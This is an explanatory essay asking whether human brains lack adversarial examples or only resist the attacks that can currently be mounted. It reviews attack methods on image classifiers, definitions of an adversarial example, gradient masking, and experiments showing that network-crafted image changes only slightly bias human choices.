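# Do human brains lack adversarial examples, or only resist the attacks we can mount?

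## What would count as an adversarial example for a human?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a system gives a wrong answer. The best-known cases are photographs that fool neural networks, the programs behind most automatic image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered pictures that a network called AlexNet had classified correctly, and AlexNet then classified the altered pictures as ostriches. The changes were hard to see, averaging about 0.65% of the range of pixel values.

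People do not appear to make mistakes like this. Human vision may differ in kind from a network's, or it may only look robust because nobody can search a brain for its mistakes the way researchers search a network. To choose between those explanations, we first have to decide what would count as such a mistake in a person, which is not obvious.

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, started with a photograph of bananas that ResNet-50, a widely used network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, can recognise. After they changed the pixel values by no more than 1% of their range, ResNet-50 classified the picture as an African crocodile. Other changes of the same size produced "baseball" and "power drill". A person sees the same bananas in all these pictures.

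### How the attack works

A network receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue at every pixel, usually scaled from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). It turns this list into a score for each class. An attacker needs to know which numbers to change and in which direction. The gradient provides this information, because it is the direction of input change that raises or lowers a system's output fastest. Training software routinely computes gradients, so an attacker with a copy of the network can get the direction for every number at once.

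Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the simplest attack based on this idea. It moves every number up or down by the same small amount ε, according to the sign of the gradient at that number. They also explained why such small changes are enough. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m. Moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε × m × n. For the banana picture, with ε = 0.01, that is about 1,505m, as much as taking about 1,500 inputs of average weight from dark to full brightness. Random speckle of the same strength mostly cancels out, and if the weights are roughly equal in size, it typically shifts the sum by only about 4m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though more than weighted sums, behave linearly enough for small changes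 to add up in the same way. The success of their one-step attack supports this.

Stronger attacks repeat the gradient step. In projected gradient descent, the attacker takes many small steps and pulls the image back inside a permitted range after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats this method as the standard tool, and Wichmann and Geirhos used it on the bananas.

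The permitted range is the perturbation budget (ε), the largest change an attacker may make, as measured by a stated norm. A norm is a rule for expressing the size of a change as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the overall length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. The banana attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01.

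Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the system's answers to chosen inputs, called queries. An attacker who cannot inspect the target may build the attack on a surrogate model, a network that stands in for the target, and hope that it transfers. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a system other than the one it was made for. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their images also fooled other networks, even ones trained on entirely separate data. Attacks often transfer well when the attacker uses several surrogates together. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) reproduces an experiment in which images built to fool four networks at once left a fifth with an accuracy between 0% and 6%. Surrogates are also the main way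 to attack a person, since a brain supplies no gradients.

The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem in two layers:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its label, θ is the network's adjustable parameters, S is the set of changes δ within the budget, and L measures how wrong the network is. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each image, and the outer part adjusts the network to reduce its error on the changed images. This training produces a robust network, meaning one that resists small perturbations. Its robust accuracy is the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a budget.

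Results on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, show how much adversarial training helps. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), an ordinary network classified 91.67% of clean pictures correctly, but only 0.04% under attack at ℓ∞ 4/255. Researchers often write attack budgets as fractions of 255 because image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used adversarial training to reach 73.71% accuracy under attack at ℓ∞ 8/255.

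### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos propose using the same definition of an adversarial example for people as for networks. Suppose a system f gives an image i its correct label l, so that f(i) = l. A change δ within the budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, makes an untargeted adversarial example if the system then gives any other label, so that f(i + δ) ≠ l. It makes a targeted one if the system gives a wrong label t that the attacker chose beforehand, so that f(i + δ) = t. Against an ordinary network, an attacker can make a targeted example for practically any starting image and any target class.

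Their crocodile conjecture is that no change with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 0.01 will make a person see a crocodile in the picture of bananas. They concede that, strictly speaking, the answer is unknown, and say they would be proved wrong if viewers looked straight at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, had to choose between "banana" and "crocodile", and chose "crocodile". They doubt this will happen because people recognise objects largely by shape, and a tiny perturbation cannot change an object's outline much.

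Many images mislead people, but Wichmann and Geirhos rule out most of them as adversarial examples. Hard images, such as a badly lit animal half behind a bush, cause errors in any visual system even without tampering. Ambiguous images, such as the drawing that can be a duck or a rabbit, support two readings from the start. Visual illusions depend on special arrangements, such as the notched discs that make people see a triangle nobody drew. These effects all depend on the particular picture, whereas someone attacking a network can start with an ordinary, clear picture and alter it so that the network assigns it any class they choose.

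There is another reason to require that the starting image be arbitrary. Any system that sorts a continuous range of pictures into categories must have borders between them, and a tiny change is enough to move a picture across a border if it is already close. Somewhere between a clear cat and a clear dog, there are two nearly identical images, one of which a viewer calls a cat and the other a dog. If such pairs counted as adversarial examples, people would necessarily have them, and so would any artificial system that replaced them. It is more informative to ask whether a tiny change can also alter how a viewer classifies a clear image, far from any border that people can notice.

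Goodfellow, who coined the term while working on the 2013 paper, now prefers a wider definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, however large the change and whether or not it succeeds. He counts his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which he set up to confuse a vision system. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) similarly object to the focus on small changes, because a real attacker seldom has to start from a clean image and stay close to it. That is a sound point about security, but under the wide definition humans clearly have adversarial examples. Camouflage, forged banknotes and many illusions are designed to mislead human eyes and succeed, so the contrast with neural networks appears only when the change is small.

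### The labelling problem

When a network labels a picture of bananas a crocodile, people know the label is wrong because they can see the bananas. If the target is a person instead, human judgment is itself being tested, so it is no longer an independent standard for the right answer.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tried to fool people with images made using neural networks. They pointed out that if an adversarial example were defined as an input on which a system departs from human judgment, no human could ever fall for one. Requiring the change to be imperceptible would also rule out human examples, since a person who sees a different object has perceived something. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*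 that whatever function assigns the true labels has no adversarial perturbations at any input.

A person can therefore be wrong only relative to some other standard. One candidate is the label of the original image. If the picture showed bananas before it was altered, "crocodile" is an error. Another is the real object, since a banana painted green and scaly is still a banana. This standard works well for physical objects but badly for altered image files, which no longer record a real scene. The last candidate is the person's own judgment under better viewing conditions, such as more time, a closer look or the original image for comparison.

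Machine learning theory already has terms for these choices. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted existing definitions of an adversarial example into three kinds, according to what each compares with the system's answer to the changed image.

| Definition | An attack succeeds if the answer to the changed image differs from | What that means for a person |
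|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | the system's own answer to the original image | The viewer saw bananas before the change and sees a crocodile after it |
| Corrupted instance | the correct label of the original image | The viewer reports a crocodile in a picture that began as bananas |
| Error region | the correct label of the changed image | The viewer reports a crocodile in a changed picture that still shows bananas |

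The definitions agree when the system classifies the original correctly and the change is too small to alter the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, note that both conditions roughly hold for accurate image classifiers and small perturbation budgets, which is why engineers can usually ignore the distinction. The distinction matters for a system that is always right, because such a system has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition but may look fragile under the other two.

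Diochnos and colleagues consider a system that has learned exactly the correct rule, which is to answer yes only if ten particular switches are all on. If the switches are set at random, it takes about five flips on average to change the system's answer, so its robustness is about five flips by the prediction-change definition. By the error-region definition, its robustness is infinite, because the new answer is always correct.

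A person whose judgment defines the truth is in the same position as that system, so the choice of definition changes the question. Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, the question is whether a small alteration can change someone's category percept, the kind of object the person reports seeing. An experimenter can test that directly, but may count cases in which the altered picture really does show a crocodile. Under the error-region definition, the question is whether people can be wrong about what the altered picture shows, and an experimenter needs a separate source of truth to test that. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) argues that, in practice, nobody can measure error-region mistakes even for networks, because perturbed images usually come without labels of their own. Researchers get round this by copying the label from the original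 image. Goodfellow regards the main purpose of a norm budget as marking out a neighbourhood where copying is safe.

Elsayed and colleagues took the label of the clean image as the correct answer for the altered one. They found that crafted changes could sway people's answers when pictures were shown for about a fifteenth of a second, but viewers without a time limit generally still saw the original class. The unhurried viewers' answers were therefore grounds for calling the hurried viewers' changed answers mistakes. This check fails if people still see a different class with no time limit, and Elsayed and colleagues said that future work on unhurried viewers would need a better source of truth than human labelling.

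Copying the original picture's label to the attacked version can fail at budgets that researchers commonly use. The Livermore team took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 pictures that their robust network had misclassified under attack at ℓ∞ 8/255, and had three team members and the language model GPT-4 label them. They judged 727 to be invalid, meaning that the labelled object was no longer recognisable. For about 280 of these (39%), most of the human viewers made the same wrong choice as the network. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases from CIFAR-100, which has equally small pictures in 100 classes. At the same budget, both the network and people mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain.

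Those 280 pictures are adversarial examples for humans under the corrupted-instance definition. Under the error-region definition, with human judgment as the truth, they are classified correctly, because the attack changed the object and both people and the network reported the new one. The evidence is thin, since the few labellers belonged to the research team and pictures 32 pixels wide hold so little detail that a small change can alter what they show. The same 8/255 change to a large photograph leaves far more of the object intact. But more data of this kind would not decide between the two descriptions, because they differ in what they call the result.

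The crocodile conjecture treats the original image's label as correct and allows only perturbations so small that hardly anyone would argue the bananas had become a crocodile. This makes it a clean test, but it does not address larger perturbations, where most of the dispute lies.

### How small is a small change?

Experimenters state their budgets in different norms, so their numbers can't be compared directly. If all n values in a picture change by the maximum allowed amount, ε, the ℓ2 norm of the change is ε × √n. For a 224-by-224 colour picture, √n is about 388, so dividing an ℓ2 norm by 388 gives the root-mean-square change, a kind of average change per value.

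| Budget | Largest ℓ2 norm it allows | Root-mean-square change at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 0.01 (crocodile conjecture) | 3.9 | 1.0% of the pixel range |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.2 | 3.1% |
| ℓ2 30 | 30 | 7.7% |
| ℓ∞ 32/255 (Elsayed and colleagues) | 48.7 | 12.5% |

An ℓ2 budget of 30 is thus nearly eight times what the crocodile conjecture allows, and the budget of Elsayed and colleagues is more than twelve times what it allows. The ℓ2 norm that an ℓ∞ budget allows also depends on picture size. On a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 norm of only 1.7.

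The conversion works in only one direction. An ℓ∞ budget forces the attacker to spread the change thinly, while an ℓ2 budget lets him concentrate it. With an ℓ2 norm of 30, he could turn a solid patch of about 17 by 17 pixels, roughly 300 in all, from black to white and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Neither norm measures what a change does to the object. Muthukumar and colleagues show a picture of a rose hip with several alterations of equal ℓ∞ norm. Noise, blur and stronger colour leave it a rose hip, but another alteration of the same size turns it into something else.

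A disturbance can mislead people even when they see it, and one they fail to notice usually doesn't change their answer. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* surveyed 330 people, who looked at bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and said whether anyone had tampered with them. They did poorly when the disturbance was 1/255 or 2/255, were right more often than not at 4/255, and caught over 80% at 8/255. The conjecture's limit of 0.01 equals 2.55/255, so it is near the edge of what people notice when they have been told what to look for. Elsayed and colleagues chose 32/255 knowing that viewers would see the disturbance.

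### What the competing hypotheses predict

One hypothesis is that people have no adversarial examples, meaning that any change large enough to alter what an unhurried viewer sees in a clear picture also alters what the picture shows. If so, attacks limited to an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.01 should keep failing, even with better surrogate models, more queries or recordings from visual neurons. When attacks with large budgets succeed, other viewers with time to look should agree that the target object is now there. Human vision would then show that robust vision is possible, which is the basis of the existence-proof argument for building it artificially.

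A second possibility is that such inputs exist but we cannot find them. Within the conjecture's limit, each stored value of the banana picture can move by up to two steps in either direction, so the number of possible pictures has about 105,000 digits. People have looked at practically none of them. Diochnos and colleagues stress that the formal definitions require only that a harmful input exists, even if finding it is computationally infeasible. Some network defences look strong because they deny the attacker a useful gradient, but they fail against images made using another network. Goodfellow calls this gradient masking. If the brain resists attacks for the same reason, the smallest image change that alters which category a person sees should keep shrinking as attackers gain better access, towards the sizes that fool ordinary networks.

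Such inputs may instead exist, but only at larger budgets. Human vision would then resemble a very robust network. Below a certain budget, no attack would work, however well informed the attacker. In a range above it, crafted changes would mislead people about pictures that still show the original object. Improved attacks should lower the necessary budget for a while and then stop helping. To distinguish this view from the view that people have no adversarial examples, we would need to know whether the misled viewers would correct themselves on a better look. The labelling problem therefore returns at exactly the budgets where the two views differ.

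Elsayed and colleagues could not tell from their results why viewers who weren't rushed resisted the attack. Feedback connections in the brain, given time to act, might make these viewers fundamentally more robust. Or they might be just as vulnerable, but to images that can't be designed using networks without such connections. If people saw a crocodile in even one image of something else after a perturbation of ℓ∞ 0.01, that would refute both the claim that humans have no adversarial examples and the claim that fooling them takes larger perturbations. Failed attempts are harder to interpret, because a weak attack also fails against a vulnerable system. They are most informative when the same attack, with no better access and no larger perturbation, fools a network that is itself hard to fool.

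## Why is a brain harder to attack than a neural network?

Attacks on networks rely on access that nobody has to a brain. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that human perception varies at random, depends on what the person saw before, and provides no gradients, so the standard methods do not work on people. These obstacles may be hiding real weaknesses. To judge how much they could hide, we need to know what each kind of attack requires and how hard it would be to get the same thing from a person.

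### What projected gradient descent requires

Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, used projected gradient descent to make a network called VGG19 classify 48 pictures of faces and objects as gibbons. They began by adding random noise to each picture, up to 48 units per pixel value on the scale from 0 to 255. They then ran the noisy picture through the network and computed its loss, a number that gets smaller as the network's output moves towards "gibbon". Working backwards through the layers, the software found the gradient of that loss for all 150,528 values. They moved every value by one unit in the helpful direction, and pulled back any value that had strayed more than 48 units from the original. In symbols, each step was

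xₙ₊₁ = clip[ xₙ − α × sign(gradient of the loss at xₙ) ]

where α is the step size, here 1, and "clip" is the pulling back. They repeated this up to 20 times and stopped as soon as the network answered "gibbon", which it eventually did for all 48 pictures.

Someone attacking a brain lacks almost everything this procedure uses, starting with the gradient. A brain should have a gradient in the mathematical sense, since brightening one pixel presumably changes a person's chance of answering "crocodile" by a minute amount. We can't compute it because nobody knows the strength of every connection in the visual system. That is a limit of today's tools, and recordings from visual neurons already partly overcome it.

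VGG19 also gives the same answer every time it receives the same picture. People don't, because neurons fire somewhat irregularly and attention drifts. Better instruments won't remove this variability, because it is a property of brains, but an experimenter can average it out over many trials. Averaging takes time because people are slow. In the study by Elsayed and colleagues, 38 volunteers each completed between 140 and 950 trials of about three seconds. This slowness is also a property of brains, but experimenters can collect more trials by recruiting more people.

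An attacker can copy a network, query the copies in parallel and reset each one to exactly the same state after every query. A person remembers a picture they have just seen, so showing it to them 10,000 times does not give 10,000 independent measurements. Changing with experience is part of how a living brain works, whereas our inability to copy one is a limit of technology, though probably a lasting one.

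Finally, a network receives exactly the numbers the attacker chose. In a demonstration that Elsayed and colleagues reproduce, the change that makes a network label a panda as a gibbon is too small to store in an ordinary image file. A person instead receives light from a screen through an eye that moves, blurs the picture, and resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze. To account for this, Elsayed and colleagues seated people 61 centimetres from the screen, had them look at a cross, and gave their surrogate networks an extra layer that imitated the eye's blur. Better displays and eye tracking would give more precise control over what the eye receives, but they would not change its poor resolution away from the centre of gaze, which removes fine patterns before they can affect the brain.

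### Attacks that use only answers

An attacker without access to gradients can estimate them. The method in *ZOO* (2017) works on networks that report a score for each class. The attacker raises one pixel value by a small amount h, records the score f, lowers the value by h instead, and records the score again. The slope for value i is then

gᵢ ≈ [ f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

where eᵢ stands for a change to value i alone. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one complete gradient takes 536,406 queries. *ZOO* reduces the cost by updating small random batches of values as soon as their slopes are known, and by searching a smaller space of possible changes. Its h is 0.0001 of the pixel range, about a fortieth of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, so an attacker of people would need much coarser probes.

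Decision-based attacks need even less information, because the attacker sees only the winning label. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) describes a widely used one, HopSkipJump. The attacker starts with a picture that the network already puts in a wrong class, and searches along the line between that picture and the original for the border where the label changes. At the border, the attacker adds many random patterns to the picture, each separately, and notes which side each result lands on. Adding up the patterns from one side and subtracting those from the other gives an estimate of the gradient. The attacker takes a step in that direction, searches back towards the original for the border, and repeats. The picture gradually becomes more like the original while keeping its wrong label.

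Working at the border between two categories would matter with people too. Viewers call a clear picture of bananas "bananas" almost every time, and they still do after a slight change, so their answers don't show how the change affects them. To measure that effect, an experimenter would have to use a picture that viewers call a crocodile about half the time.

These attacks now need far fewer queries. The first decision-based attack needed over 100,000 on large photographs, and later ones cut that by a factor of 10 to 1,000, according to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025). When scores are available, Square Attack needs an average of 401 queries to fool ResNet-50 at ℓ∞ 0.05, according to *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025). Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do better with labels alone in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack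 with Theoretical Foundations*. They push every pixel value up or down by the same amount, then flip the direction for whole blocks of pixels and keep the flips that bring the border closer. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a similar search for the harder task of making the network output a class chosen in advance, and take their starting directions from a photograph of that class.

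| Label-only attack | Aim | Target network | ℓ∞ budget | Success | Median queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Any wrong class | ResNet-50, large photographs | 0.05 | 100% within 3,000 queries | 39 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Chosen class | DenseNet-121, large photographs | 0.2 | 40% within 5,000 | 645 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Chosen class | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 81% within 5,000 | 1,300 |
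| Yuan and colleagues | Chosen class | ResNet-50 with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 5.7% within 5,000 | — |

The targeted attack on large photographs is the closest match to making someone see a crocodile. Its budget of 0.2 is 20 times what the crocodile conjecture allows, yet it failed on most pictures against DenseNet-121, an ordinary network with no special defence, when the attacker had one example of the target class. With 30 examples, it succeeded on 77%. If people were exactly as fragile as DenseNet-121, an experimenter who asked them 5,000 questions about each picture would probably find no crocodile at a budget of 0.01.

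### What it would take to query a person

The simplest way to estimate a gradient from a person is to use the same one-value-at-a-time method. An experimenter would brighten a single value in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, ask whether the picture shows a crocodile, and repeat this for each of the three colour values in every pixel. If answers were free of noise and took one second each, this would take 150,528 trials, or about 42 hours.

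But a person answers yes or no instead of giving a score, so the experimenter has to estimate a probability from repeated answers. For N independent trials near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / N), so reducing it to half a percentage point takes 10,000 trials. Doing this for every value takes about 1.5 billion trials, or 48 years without a break at one second each and over 140 years at three seconds each.

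An error of half a percentage point is also far too large for estimating the effect of each value separately in people. Suppose that changing all the values together, each in its best direction, would raise a viewer's "crocodile" answers from 50% to 100%, and that every value contributed equally. Changing one value would then shift that percentage by about 0.0003 points, roughly 1/1,500 of the measurement error.

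HopSkipJump's approach of changing all the values at once is far more efficient, because every answer then carries information about every value. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues worked out how many queries it needs:

n ≈ [ C² / (1 − C²) ] × (d − 1) / α²

Here d is the number of values the attacker varies. C measures how well the estimate lines up with the true gradient, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match, and α measures how much each answer reveals. A C of 0.1 is far better than chance, since a random direction among 150,528 values typically scores below 0.003.

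For a network whose label flips cleanly at the border, α is about 0.8, and reaching C = 0.1 takes roughly 2,400 queries. A person's answers change gradually. If we assume, as before, that the best possible change takes a viewer from 50% to 100%, a random pattern of equal ℓ2 norm typically shifts the answer by only 0.13 percentage points. This makes α about 1/√d, or 0.0026, so reaching the same C takes about 229 million trials. At one trial a second, this mediocre estimate of one gradient would take seven years.

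When α is 1/√d, the number of trials grows with the square of d, so varying fewer dimensions makes an attack much shorter. Liu and colleagues searched over blocks of pixels instead of single values, which reduced about 150,000 dimensions to as few as 6,000. With 6,000 dimensions, the formula gives about 364,000 trials for each gradient step. One person answering continuously would need just over four days to complete them, and 100 people would need about an hour each. An attack with 20 gradient steps would take each of the 100 people about 20 hours, which is expensive but feasible for vision laboratories.

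Searching with blocks of pixels reduces the work only if patterns made of blocks can exploit the weakness. In the networks that Liu and colleagues studied, the most influential parts of the gradient changed sign almost from one pixel to the next, so much of their effect cancels within a larger block. Block searches still fooled those networks. Nobody knows how finely a person's gradient varies across an image, though the eye's blur limits how fine it can be.

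Pooling many people's answers measures the gradient of an average viewer, so it too is useful only if people share their weaknesses. If each brain has its own, the average is misleading. Pooling also adds to the noise, which weakens attacks designed for networks. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made one answer in 20 wrong at random, on pictures of handwritten digits, the perturbation that HopSkipJump needed grew nearly fourfold. Their own version, PopSkipJump, estimates the noise as it runs and makes more queries where the answers are less reliable. It found perturbations as small as those needed without the added noise, but at high noise levels it could take a million queries, or almost 12 days at one a second. They remark that decision-based attacks could in principle target anything that answers enough queries, even humans.

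A surrogate model saves far more trials than any of this. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes hybrid attacks in which the attacker learns from a surrogate what successful changes look like, and queries the real target only to make adjustments. In the extreme case, the surrogate supplies the whole attack and people only judge the finished pictures. If a crafted change moves answers from 50% to 60%, about 400 trials are enough to show it clearly, or about seven minutes at one trial a second. But the attacker can find only those human weaknesses that the surrogate shares.

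### The case for hidden fragility

Many networks have looked robust for the same reasons that a brain is hard to attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences against white-box attacks that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking built into the design of the defence. The researchers adapted their attacks to each design and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

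They found three ways in which a defence can obfuscate gradients, and each has a rough counterpart in the brain.

- Some defences include an operation that has no usable slope. The attacker runs the picture forward through the real network, but substitutes a smooth approximation of that operation when computing the gradient. Neurons likewise communicate in all-or-nothing spikes.
- Other defences add randomness, so any single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random runs. Neural activity is noisy in a comparable way.
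- A third group feeds the output of one computation into the next many times over, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables to avoid the loop. The visual cortex is full of feedback connections that process a picture repeatedly.

A defence modelled on biology had already failed in this way. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017), by Aran Nayebi and Surya Ganguli, proposed training networks so that their units stay almost fully on or almost fully off. Gradient attacks mostly failed against the resulting networks. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, built a small network of this type, which kept 96.6% accuracy under a one-step attack. For 97.9% of the pictures, however, the computed gradient was exactly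 zero everywhere, so the attack had not changed the picture. When they took the gradient from a copy of the network with less extreme units and used it against the original, accuracy fell to 1.7%. They had not seen Nayebi and Ganguli's code, so they could not be sure that the same attack would defeat those networks. An experimenter would have the same problem with a viewer who answers "bananas" on every trial, because a gradient cannot be estimated from answers that never change.

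Later cases show how much work an adapted attack can take. One defence, partly inspired by human vision, combined noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first tried a standard suite of attacks, which left the defence with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. Projected gradient descent with 500 steps reduced that to 54.0%. They then designed perturbations against a version of the network without the component that masked the gradient and applied them to the full network, which lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over the defence's randomness and making some further adjustments lowered it to about 11%. These figures correct an early version of the study, in which a bug allowed perturbations larger than the budget. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues concluded that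 a resemblance to human vision can inspire a defence but is not trustworthy evidence that it works.

If networks with noise, loops and unusable gradients turned out to be fragile once someone attacked them properly, then the failure of crude attacks on people is weak evidence that people are robust. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that several defences that randomise a network's answers gave almost no extra protection against PopSkipJump, an attack that uses no gradients and overcame the noise by querying the network more times. Noise of that kind slows an attack but doesn't move the boundary between the classes.

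The track record of failed defences is a poor guide to brains, though, because designers usually started with an ordinary, fragile network and added something that stopped the known attacks. Hiding the gradient is an easy way to do that, so defences that merely hide it were bound to be common. Nobody designed the brain to defeat gradient attacks. The analogy is weaker for that reason, but it still has some force because gradient masking can also arise by accident. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in fully differentiable networks that have none of the usual causes.

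Not every defence failed. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and their attacks left it with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. So a network can really resist small perturbations, but a label-only attack can make that resistance look far stronger than it is. Yuan and colleagues used a label-only attack on a network with the same kind of training, at nearly the same budget, and succeeded on only 5.7% of pictures. Part of the gap arises because they had to reach a chosen class, which is harder than causing any error. Still, if thousands of queries to a person found no adversarial examples, that person's brain might have none, or a white-box attack might be able to fool it about half the time.

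One warning sign that an attack is failing because of masked gradients, according to Athalye and colleagues, is that a black-box attack does better than a white-box one. Nobody can make that comparison for a brain yet, because no white-box attack on a brain exists. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that even for networks, passing such checks doesn't rule out masked gradients, because some masked networks show none of the listed signs.

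### Why don't attacks on networks transfer to people?

A good reply to the argument from hidden fragility is that if a brain were an ordinary fragile classifier behind a layer of noise, images that fool networks should fool people as well. Transferred attacks need no access to the target, so masked gradients don't stop them, and Zhang and colleagues made much of their progress this way. Such attacks can also work between very different systems. Elsayed and colleagues note that images designed to fool a deep network may also fool a decision tree, a much simpler program that classifies by a sequence of yes-or-no tests.

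Images made to fool neural networks mostly don't fool people. Han and colleagues showed their gibbon images to 14 people for 300 milliseconds each, and asked them to press a button whenever two pictures in a row were both animate or both inanimate. People did as well with the attacked pictures as with clean ones, although the attack could change each pixel by up to 48/255, nearly a fifth of its range. The task was coarse, and mistaking a human face for a gibbon's would not have counted as an error, because both are animate. But half the pictures showed objects, and anyone who saw a gibbon in those would have made errors. The effect that Elsayed and colleagues found required ten surrogate networks with imitation retinas, large pixel changes and a very brief glimpse.

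This evidence counts heavily against the idea that people share the weaknesses of ordinary networks and we simply lack the access to exploit them. It is much weaker evidence against weaknesses that only human vision has. Transfer depends on similarity, and Liu and colleagues note that attacks guided by a surrogate do markedly worse when the target has a different architecture or handles a different kind of image. People differ from networks in both respects. In work that Wichmann and Geirhos review, people's mistakes overlapped with those of even the best of 52 networks only about half as much as with other people's. Szegedy and colleagues trained their networks separately, but on the same kind of data with the same sort of labels, and people don't learn to see from a million captioned photographs.

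Another warning sign is an attack that fails even with an unlimited budget. Such an attack should always succeed, so if it doesn't, the attack is at fault. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a case in which the attacker could set every pixel to any value, yet the network still classified 16% of the images correctly. Standard attacks on people fail this test badly. An attacker with a large enough budget can easily fool a person by replacing the bananas with a picture of a crocodile, but when researchers magnify a standard perturbation until it is plainly visible, people see no meaningful structure in it. An attack that can't produce a crocodile even when it can change every pixel freely is a poor test of whether a small change could make people see one. A better test would use surrogates that respond to pictures more as people do, so that their gradients point towards changes that people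 can see.

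## Can neural networks design small image changes that alter what people see?

In the first controlled test, Elsayed and colleagues used ordinary networks as surrogates for human vision and asked volunteers to sort pictures into two classes, such as cats and dogs or spiders and snakes. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast random patterns to cut short further processing. Some pictures carried a change of up to 32/255, designed to make networks misclassify them as the other class. Others carried the same kind of change turned upside down, which kept its size and texture but almost never altered a network's classification.

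People made more mistakes with the crafted changes than with the flipped ones. When Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues republished the experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), they reported a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points. To check that the changes did more than degrade the images, Elsayed and colleagues also showed things that belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane altered to make networks answer "dog". Viewers could only answer "cat" or "dog", and they picked the answer the change was designed to produce more often than chance.

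Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255. In their most informative experiment, about 390 people recruited online saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. For example, one version of an omelette was changed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials, people were asked which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Averaged over all sizes of change, they picked the version changed towards the object they were asked about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Their answers changed with the question, so they can't simply have been picking the sharper or less distorted picture.

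The smallest of these budgets, 2/255, is within the crocodile conjecture's limit of 2.55/255. At that budget, people chose the version designed to match the question 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A network that was not used to design the changes chose that version 85.3% of the time.

### Why a biased choice is not a changed percept

Someone who sees an omelette in both pictures still has to press one of the two buttons, so a very faint influence can show up across thousands of answers even if nobody sees a cat. If each choice is modelled in the usual way, as a comparison between two noisy impressions, a rate of 52% means the two versions differ in "catness" by only about 7% of the typical noise in a single impression. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, say that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily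 and still saw the original object clearly. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single pictures and asked what they contained, people made few errors even at 16/255.

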